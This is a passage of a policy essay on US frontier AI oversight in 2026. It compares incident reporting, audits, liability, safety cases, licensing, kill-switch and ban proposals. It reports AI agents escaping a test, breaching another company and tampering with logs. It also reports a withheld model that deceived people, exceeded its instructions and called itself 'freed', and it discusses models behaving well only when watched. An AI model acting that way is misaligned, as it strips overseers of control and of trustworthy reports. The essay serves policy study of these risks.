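| California's frontier AI law | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
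| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | In principle, with definitions close to California's |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supports a binding law | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Uncertain if the model has never been on the market |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Legal basis unclear | Immediately | Yes, since a model under test prompted it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, and loss of control counts even if nobody suffers harm |
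| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | No, it leaves out structured testing |

Utah's legislature also considered a 15-day deadline, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The differences between these deadlines matter less than they seem to, because most of the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the breach on 20 July. The FRONTIER Act would have given it until 23 July to report, and California's law, if it applied, until 4 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made it disclose sooner. The delay came earlier, during the week or so when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

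The same is true of the Medicare portal. A 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by 69 days if the developer had noticed the access on the day it happened, but would have changed almost nothing if it noticed only in September. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the clock starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company that never searches its logs might never have to report. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require developers to keep records of what their models do and check them regularly. Such checks can work, as Anthropic's review in July found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April.

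Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a trigger without defining it. The Canary Institute thinks the term covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, but wants Congress to write that into the bill. Otherwise, a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could switch off. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, has asked for new language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

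This could take a long time to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but four years later there was still no agreed definition of a reportable incident, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A narrow definition would miss the small failures that give early warning, while a very broad one could overwhelm a small office with reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file. The simplest test would probably be whether a model reached a computer, account or network that its developer had not authorised it to use. That would cover all the incidents described above, and a developer can apply it without estimating how dangerous the event was.

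A regulator that receives reports from every company can also notice patterns across cases. Daniel Ho of Stanford University made this point in 2025, when he urged lawmakers to combine tests before release with reports of adverse events afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Medicines regulators use both because a trial of a few thousand patients will miss a rare side effect.

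Mandatory reporting could also have a bad effect. The Canary Institute observes that a company can reduce the number of escapes it has to report by training a model that does not try to escape or, unintentionally, by training one that tries only when nobody is watching. A regulator would therefore be unwise to treat a falling number of reports as proof of safety, or to punish companies simply for reporting a lot.

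### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the authorities what a company knows and has not reported. They are the only source here that does not depend on the company's cooperation, but they cannot reveal what nobody inside has noticed. In the Medicare case, a whistleblower could have helped only if someone at the developer knew about the access before September.

Speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. Employees at frontier developers may hold shares worth millions of dollars, so even an unspoken threat can keep them quiet.

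California's law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer in another department who sees something alarming gets less protection.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. The last category matters because an agent can escape from a test without its developer breaking any law. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Obernolte's House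 version has not had a committee vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public send the Under Secretary a confidential report, but it does not bar companies from firing employees who do so. The discussion draft that became the bill did include that protection. Restoring it would cost the government very little.

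### Monitoring computing power

Large training runs need large clusters of chips, and the owners of those clusters know how much computing power their customers use because they charge for it. A government can require the owners to report this. President Biden's 2023 order did so for clusters able to perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ calculations. Training runs usually achieve less than half the theoretical speed, so the order applied to clusters that could produce a frontier model in about a month. Trump revoked the order, and the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no replacement for it.

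With this kind of monitoring, a government would know who can train a frontier model and roughly when a company has begun an unusually large training run. It could also catch developers that had failed to register. This source of information is the most relevant to Bengio's current concern with the stages before release.

Measuring computing power at data centres would have revealed almost nothing about the incidents of 2026. About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. If each had processed 5 million tokens, ten times what a model needs for a researcher's day of work, together they would have used 6 billion. That is less than 0.1 per cent of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could generate in a day, too small a share for any data-centre meter to detect. Such measurements also don't show what a model is doing, and a developer can spread a run over several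 sites or rent chips in another country.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

An auditor with full access could in principle see what the other sources miss, including a test's design and logs and the capabilities of an unreleased model. Before the July test, an auditor might have asked how OpenAI knew the environment was isolated and who was watching the traffic that left it.

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside check. An annual auditor would establish whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough, including for models in internal use. That organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72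 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

This provides much of what Bengio and colleagues asked for in *Science*, but they wanted auditors on site from the start of development. The bill defines a frontier model as one that a developer has trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so an auditor might have no clear right to examine a new model until most of its training was over. The auditor could still inspect the developer's general safety practices throughout.

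Full access is of limited use without good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and the people who verify them are truly independent. In the July breach, the agents tried to tamper with the evidence of their actions, so an auditor who arrived six months later would have depended on whatever logs the agents could not reach. The sponsors' summary includes no duty to keep such logs, although the Under Secretary could perhaps add one by regulation.

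It is harder to make auditors independent, because the developer pays them. The bill forbids tying payment to the result of an annual audit, and bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other. It would also let the government withdraw a verifier's licence if models it approved prove unsafe. But a strict verifier could still expect to lose business. Gabriel Weil, whose argument the Center for AI Safety summarises, therefore prefers mandatory insurance, because an insurer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to inspect carefully. That should work for ordinary accidents, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer. The Indian experiment with factory auditors suggests a simpler remedy, in which a public body assigns the verifiers and pays them from a common fund.

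Two developers have promised to admit outside evaluators without being legally required to. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its models and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In October, however, Reuters reported that the companies had sought to limit how evaluators may use what they learn.

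Some limits on what evaluators can disclose are reasonable. An evaluator may later work for a competitor, and in the months before Anthropic's stock market launch, an evaluator could have learned things that would move the share price. But an evaluator who finds a danger and is allowed to tell only the company has no more power than a worried employee. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment had a similar but milder effect, because they kept evidence from the public. At a minimum, evaluators need the right to take a serious concern to a public authority without asking the company first.

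The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would avoid the problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of the current bills but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The government would also have to recruit the evaluators, and CAISI already struggles to keep a director. Meanwhile, the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors will be in place soon, but the developers will choose them.

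### The November revision

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a reworked FRONTIER Act. The new version would protect stronger state laws and widen the duty to report incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Developers would also have to disclose and submit to audit any recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build new models largely on their own.

The last addition would fill a large gap. The July text requires summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer whose AI systems had doubled the pace of its research could reasonably argue that no such incident was foreseeable and leave the speedup out of its summaries. Disclosing what METR found at Anthropic would still have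 been voluntary under that text.

The requirement will be useful only if regulators say what companies must measure. Anthropic's staff polls and METR's estimate, for example, differed widely on how much AI had sped up the company's work. If each company can choose its own measure, officials will not be able to compare companies.

There is more agreement on disclosure and audits than on most of AI policy. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates supported both (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The deadline also applies to the AI Incident Reporting Act, a Republican bill with one sponsor. It has been in committee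 since 25 June (LegiScan, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Act*), more than two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

### Secrets, leaks and paperwork

Developers have good reason to protect some of what auditors would see. A competitor that learned how a company trains its models could save months of work, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for its redactions. The FRONTIER Act would let companies remove trade secrets from published reports if they explain why, but the Under Secretary would receive the full text. Annual auditors might have to read documents on the company's premises and leave their notes there. These are sensible compromises if someone other than the company can reject a redaction. The July text allows the Under Secretary to set standards for redactions but does not require it.

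A second worry is that a government office that collects reports about dangerous capabilities would attract spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any. The best protection is to collect less. Officials need to know that a model can do something dangerous and what the developer is doing about it, but they rarely need the instructions, and they can examine the model's weights at the developer's site instead of storing a copy. Developers are targets too, so keeping the information from the government does not make it safe.

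The complaint that all this would produce paperwork without insight is harder to answer. The July text requires only that an incident report give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Later regulations would set any other requirements. The Canary Institute adds that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or compel testimony, so officials would know only what the developer chose to report.

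Aviation handles this with two separate bodies. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to one, and they usually escape punishment if they do so promptly, which produces many honest reports. The other, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can compel people to hand over evidence. The United States tried something similar for hacking in 2022 with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which published a frank report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. But that board was created by executive order, could not compel evidence, and depended on the administration's support. A new administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a major breach of American telephone companies.

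An AI investigator with legal authority could establish facts that a form would not reveal, such as whether the Hugging Face breach came mainly from engineering errors, as LeCun believes, or from something in the way OpenAI trains its models, and whether other developers should expect the same. METR began investigating this in August, but had no legal power to demand anything OpenAI did not want to share.

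## What would governments need the power to refuse or stop?

In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model because tests had found that it deceived people and took actions nobody had authorised. During training, the model had sometimes added unapproved instructions to the notes summarising its work, and in one of them it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one. OpenAI said this was extremely rare, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Holding the model back was probably the right decision, but it was entirely OpenAI's. No American law required the company to get permission before releasing the model.

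Proposals to change this range from lawsuits after the fact to an outright ban. The table lists them from least to most restrictive and shows whether each would have applied to the Hugging Face breach in July.

| Power | When it applies | What the developer must do | Would it have applied to the July breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm | Pay compensation | Yes, afterwards |
| If-then trigger | When a model reaches a stated capability | Add safeguards | Yes, if it covered hacking skills and internal tests |
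| Safety case | Before a risky step | Show that the risk is acceptably low | Yes, if the test counted as a risky step |
| Review before release | Between training and sale | Submit the model and wait | No, the breach happened in an internal test |
| Licensing of training | Before training | Get permission | Perhaps, through conditions on containment |
| Emergency shutdown | During an incident | Slow or stop the system | Only if officials had known within three days |
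| Prohibition | Before development | Not build the system | Only if the models had counted as superintelligence |

### Liability after harm

Liability lets people harmed by an AI system sue the developer, and a court decides whether the developer has to pay. Officials do not need to predict anything, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Lawsuits also bring out facts, because a court can order a company to hand over its records.

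It is less clear how old rules on negligence and defective products apply to a system that acts on its own. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked governments to settle this by holding developers responsible for any harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm that foreseeably comes from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Developers could then no longer defend themselves simply by saying that they had not predicted the specific harm. For example, OpenAI may not have expected its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it had removed their safeguards and told them to practise hacking, so it could have expected some kind of trouble.

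Hinton thinks lawsuits come too late, and he gives thalidomide as an example. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It damaged more than 10,000 unborn children before the company withdrew it in 1961, and the main German settlement came only in 1970. Hinton told the Guardian, as quoted by Tom's Guide, that the big technology companies want AI treated the same way. This is unfair to some of them, since Financial Express' *Same as pharma* notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all spoken of the need for some regulation. But he is right about lawsuits, because no settlement could undo the injuries.

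The argument gets stronger as the possible harm gets larger. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to guard against disasters worse than one that would bankrupt it. If AI systems took over, there would be nobody to sue. According to Common Dreams, Hinton says in the interview, "You don't get a second chance." Liability works well for accidents like the July breach, where the damage was limited and the company responsible could afford to pay.

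### If-then triggers

A law with an if-then trigger might require, for example, that if a model can break into well-defended networks without help, its developer keep it off the internet until an outside expert has approved the safeguards. Until such laws exist, Bengio and colleagues want companies to publish detailed promises in this form and let independent experts examine them. Regulators could then use the best promises to help set standards for everybody.

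It is hard to define the conditions under which a government should step in. After a workshop with 20 experts, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds for automated AI research in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. A developer reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This threshold is easy to understand, but nobody can observe when a company reaches it, because no company will try either option. If half the staff do half the work, reaching the threshold means that AI has roughly doubled the company's output. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast suggests that the company may be close, although faster progress is not the same as higher output.

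The second threshold concerns rapid self-improvement. AI agents cross it if, within about a year, they could gain the ability to kill tens of millions of people or to disrupt key government institutions. They would have to gain that ability with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. To test for this, an evaluator would have to predict the results of a year's research.

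Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If the tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length every three months, they will become about 250 times longer in two years. If a law required these practices at a given threshold, a developer that began preparing only when it reached the threshold would have to stop work for two years or break the law. The law would therefore need an earlier threshold at which preparation must begin.

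### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer makes claims specific enough to disprove, such as that agents under test cannot reach the internet, and gives evidence for each. The developer also lists what could go wrong, what it has done about it, and what would happen if a safeguard failed. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases. The government sets the acceptable level of risk, has experts check the argument, runs some tests of its own, and holds the developer liable if a claim turns out to be false.

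A hypothetical calculation shows why Bengio and colleagues want more than a test result. Suppose that 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 30 of them. It would also pass 1,805 of the 1,900 safe ones, so a model that passes would still have about a 1.6 per cent chance (30 in 1,835) of being dangerous.

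The test cuts the risk by two thirds, so it is worth running. But if ten models pass in a year, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous. To cut the risk for each model to one in a thousand, the test would have to catch about 98 per cent of dangerous models.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous models cannot detect that they are being tested. If some could, and behaved well during the test, the catch rate might fall from 70 to 30 per cent. A model that passed would then have a 3.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 5 per cent chance before testing. A second test would add little if the same models detected that one too.

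If officials have to prove that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, the 30 models that the test missed go on sale. Bengio and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows its own system best. They doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate these systems reliably. Under their approach, passing the test is one piece of evidence among several, and the developer also has to explain how it will contain and monitor the model in case the test was wrong.

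Putting the burden of proof on developers can also help them. In the example, the test flags 165 models, and 95 of them are safe. A law that banned every flagged model would stop more safe models than dangerous ones. But a safety case gives the developer a chance to show that the test was wrong.

Governments still need people who can recognise a bad safety argument. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for it the year before. An official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The outside firm appointed as independent adviser had not checked the work properly.

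AI developers can make the same mistake, and it took METR's experts to see what was wrong with the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report. A regulator that relies on safety cases can be fairly small, but it needs very capable people.

### Hinton's drug regulator

Hinton wants an independent authority to make that judgement before a model reaches the public. In the November interview he asked for something like the FDA, with companies required to give it "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He had made the same comparison in October on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions, saying that a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that a similar duty "seems like the very least we should have for AI".

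The American history of thalidomide supports his proposal even better than the German lawsuits do. In September 1960 a company asked the FDA for permission to sell the drug. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors abroad had found the link. Officials counted 17 affected American births. Kelsey could protect the public without proving the drug dangerous, because the company had to prove it safe.

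The comparison has weaknesses, though. A drug has a defined use, so researchers can test a blood pressure pill by giving it to some patients and not others, then measuring their blood pressure. A frontier model can draft a letter, explain a diagnosis, write software and look for security holes, so there is no single result to measure. Its benefits and harms are also harder to weigh because they can fall on different people. A patient who takes a drug gets most of its benefits and side effects, but Hugging Face got nothing from the OpenAI test that harmed it.

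Statistical evidence is also weak on rare disasters. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tasks. Companies run agents on so many tasks that even a far lower failure rate could cause frequent accidents. Statistics are much more useful for common harms. For example, a trial could show whether a hiring system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

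The way people use models creates other difficulties. Libnanews' *AI* points out that a useful test has to specify which version was tested and under what conditions, because a model that only writes text cannot do what an agent can. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and doses, and an AI regulator could likewise approve a model for answering questions but not for working unsupervised on the internet. It could also allow only approved security teams to use a model's hacking skills. Each decision would then cover a narrower use, for which evidence is easier to find.

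Hinton's version applies before release, so it would not have prevented the July breach. The FDA also controls trials, and a similar power over AI would fill this gap. A company that wants to test a new drug on people normally has to send the agency its plans first, and the agency can stop the trial. An AI regulator with this power could have asked OpenAI how it would keep its agents inside the test.

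### The American AI Security Act

A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would create a small part of such a system. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before releasing them, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, MeriTalk reports.

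If the NSA does not finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway. Drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 law, permission to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed the date. Kelsey avoided the deadline by declaring the thalidomide application incomplete, which made the company resubmit it and restarted the clock. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962, largely because of thalidomide.

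Still, a deadline stops an agency from blocking a product by doing nothing. The FDA lets most drug trials begin 30 days after a company submits its plans unless the agency objects, and it can halt a trial later. This default is reasonable when officials can correct a mistake afterwards. It is much more dangerous when a developer intends to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. A better rule would let a developer offer a closed model to a limited group of approved users when the deadline passes, but require a completed review before anyone publishes the weights.

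The list of dangers is also short. The model that OpenAI withheld in September had misrepresented its actions and exceeded its instructions. A reviewer who looked only for help with hacking and weapons might have approved it. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking but has no comparable record in biology, so it would need help from other agencies even to cover the current list.

### Licences to train

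Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit how much such systems may do on their own in important social roles, and require security that could withstand hackers working for a foreign state. Under licensing, a developer would need official permission before training a model above a certain size or using it internally. They wanted governments to build the capacity in advance and use it if dangerous capabilities appeared, rather than use all these powers at once.

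Licensing covers the stages that worry Bengio most, but unlike a drug regulator, an AI regulator would have no product to examine before training. Nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a licence would have to depend mainly on whether the developer can protect the weights, contain its tests and stop training if something goes wrong.

Clymer and colleagues suggest safeguards that governments could sensibly require. A developer should understand the important details of how it trains and tests its systems, even when AI does much of the work. It should also be able to detect, and if necessary shut down, AI agents that use its computers without permission, for example to start their own training run. An inspector could check some of this before training began. The most demanding requirement would be security against the best-resourced attackers, which they say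 would take years of effort.

Licensing also gives officials a lot of power over one of the world's most valuable industries, and they could abuse it or use it to protect existing companies. This is a good reason to make the conditions specific and let developers appeal.

### Emergency shutdown

The US government improvised an emergency stop in June 2026, when it blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes this as the first direct use of American export controls on a model's weights. The block was quick, but export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, so it is badly suited to a model that endangers people at home.

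The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill sets a high bar for such a risk. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives text excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

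Another bill, reported in October, would require the department to ask a judge for the order and forbid officials to halt development or use on their own. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, citing Reuters, adds that Anthropic said the bill contained proposals it had made earlier in the year. Developers have an obvious interest in being hard to stop, but requiring a judge's order would also make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked. Going to court need not cause a long delay, since American judges can issue a temporary order within hours.

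The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, require companies to keep the technical means to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After an incident, the department could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would then check. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could bring fines of $20 million a day, a serious threat given that the smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system.

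The definitions are much weaker. The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to others, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its faults.) Four kinds of event qualify:

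- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it
- pursuit by the system of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The July breach helped win support for the bill, but Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the breach would probably not have counted under it, because the agents were taking part in a structured test. One could argue that it would have counted, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the test was still running.

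The bill is just as unclear about unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering systems that companies offer to third parties, which would leave out the stronger of the two models in the July breach. The text could also mean that once a company qualifies through one product, its other expensive models are covered too. Congress should not leave a court to decide which reading is right during an emergency.

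Excluding tests makes sense because companies would have less reason to test if any alarming laboratory result could lead to a shutdown order. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system reaches any computer or account outside the test. It could also make clear that the law covers models in internal use.

The department can issue an order only after it finds that an incident "has occurred". It does not always have to wait for harm, since concealment alone is enough, but a report that a model is about to become dangerous would not be enough. In July an order would have come too late anyway, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A shutdown order also cannot stop copies of a model on machines that the developer does not control.

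TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a different objection: a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on the model. A hospital or a bank could suffer more from losing its software than from the original fault. The bill partly addresses this by telling officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether they could instead slow the system down, disable one of its abilities or go back to an earlier version. Companies would need to practise this in advance. Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants a vote before the current Congress ends in January.

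### Prohibiting superintelligence

The strictest proposal is to forbid the most advanced systems. Hinton and Bengio signed an October 2025 statement supporting a ban on AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. More than 1,500 people had signed by the time BetaKit reported on it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The range of signatories suggests that a ban could attract voters from across the political spectrum, but it is little evidence of whether a ban would work.

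Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when they announced a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Their summary covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The first category is much broader than the 2025 statement. It does not specify which humans or how many tasks, and the fellows of the Royal Society already believe that current models match the best mathematicians in many parts of their subject. Unless the final text is narrower, companies and officials could argue over whether the ban covers products already on sale.

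Hinton argues that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This will persuade people who accept his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, but many do not, including LeCun, and Hinton himself describes the estimate as personal. President Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and says that strict regulation would bankrupt the industry, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has said that Congress cannot rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues instead that governments should act without waiting for another incident to serve as a warning.

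Trump's argument about bankruptcy is weak against a narrow ban, because developers could keep selling and improving ordinary AI products. A better objection to the conditions in the 2025 statement is that it does not say who would decide that scientists agree, or how the public would give its approval. It may also be impossible to show that a superintelligent system is safe without building one, in which case a temporary ban would become permanent. Supporters could reply that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems. But few useful technologies would meet the standard Bengio set beside his signature. He wrote that scientists must first find out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when somebody wants to misuse it.

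A ban also has to apply before anybody knows what a training run will produce, so the law would have to forbid something officials can measure, such as training above a certain amount of computing power or letting AI systems improve themselves without human approval. Either rule would stop some harmless research. Enforcing a ban would therefore take much the same inspectors as a licensing system, except that they would not approve any exceptions.

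### Delay, small firms and open models

Delaying approval can lead to deaths. After Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, Americans waited years longer than Europeans for some heart drugs. A new AI model might help to find a treatment, or find security holes before criminals do, so holding it back can also do harm. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer says his bill is not about stopping AI or stifling innovation. A review of at most 60 days is short by the standards of medicine but longer by those of AI, since Chinese open models recently trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking skills. A full review would use up more than a quarter of that lead, and perhaps half. Officials could reduce the harm from delay by letting security teams use the model during the review.

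The burden on small firms is easier to avoid. Hinton's figure of a billion dollars for evidence is more than a new company could afford, but it roughly matches the whole cost of developing a drug, including the failures. Final trials usually cost tens of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues want to exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and to focus on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act use high thresholds for the same reason.

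Those thresholds could exclude dangerous models. If chips and training methods keep improving at the rates estimated in *Science*, a model that cost $100 million in computing power one year would cost about $29 million the next, and would fall below the threshold in the Kill Switch Act without being any less dangerous. The bill therefore requires the department to update its definitions every year. A revenue threshold would exempt a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing, however powerful its models were. The simplest remedy is to cover any developer that exceeds either a spending limit or a capability limit, whatever its revenue.

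Open models are the hardest case. A government can review an American model before its developer publishes the weights, and there is a good argument for reviewing it especially carefully, because publication is permanent. But people can also download a Chinese model that no American agency has reviewed. If the rules made American models much slower to release or more expensive, some users would switch to Chinese ones. In CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models, even the most secure one was far easier to misuse than its American rivals. Reviewing the strongest closed models would still give defenders a few months to prepare before open ones caught up. After that, the NSA could do nothing about a Chinese model without China's cooperation.

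## Can any of this work in one country alone?

Some of it can, because a government can make its own companies contain their tests, report accidents and pay for damage whatever other countries do. It has less reason to slow those companies down if a rival country might race ahead, and it would currently struggle to tell whether that was happening.

### Two countries that cannot see each other

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to develop AI carefully or race. The table shows invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first and higher numbers better.

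| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by matching B: if B is careful, A scores 4 for being careful and 3 for racing, but if B races, A scores 0 for being careful and 2 for racing. Caution therefore has the higher expected score only if A thinks the chance that B will be careful is more than two-thirds. B faces the same choice, so two countries that would both prefer caution can end up racing because neither trusts the other.

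Now suppose inspectors catch a racing country nine times out of ten, early enough for the other to speed up and for both to end with 2. A then needs to be only about 10 per cent sure that B won't race.

A government that expects lasting dominance from racing alone might score that outcome 5 instead of 3. Without inspections, it would race whatever the other side did. With inspections, the confidence it needs is again about 10 per cent, because cheating would usually lead to an ordinary race instead of dominance.

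Much of the disagreement between Bengio and the Trump administration is about that score. Bengio thinks the winner of a race could lose control of its own systems. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In this example, inspections help whichever view is right, but only if they catch cheating in time. An annual inspection would be useless if a year's progress took five weeks, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

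### What national rules still achieve

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so those two governments can do the most alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. American law could have required better containment at all three without China's help. That would also have been in America's interest, since Hugging Face, one of the organisations hacked, is an American company.

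National rules do less to prevent misuse, because criminals can probably wait a few months and download a Chinese model that hacks as well as today's best closed models.

Other countries have less control but some influence. The EU can keep a model off its market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Countries without such companies can still contribute knowledge. Eileen Donahoe gave the International AI Safety Report and Singapore's work on research priorities as examples, at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. None of this would stop an AI agent that escaped in California from reaching a server in Oslo, which helps to explain why Norway has been among the countries asking for international oversight.

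### The Venice statement

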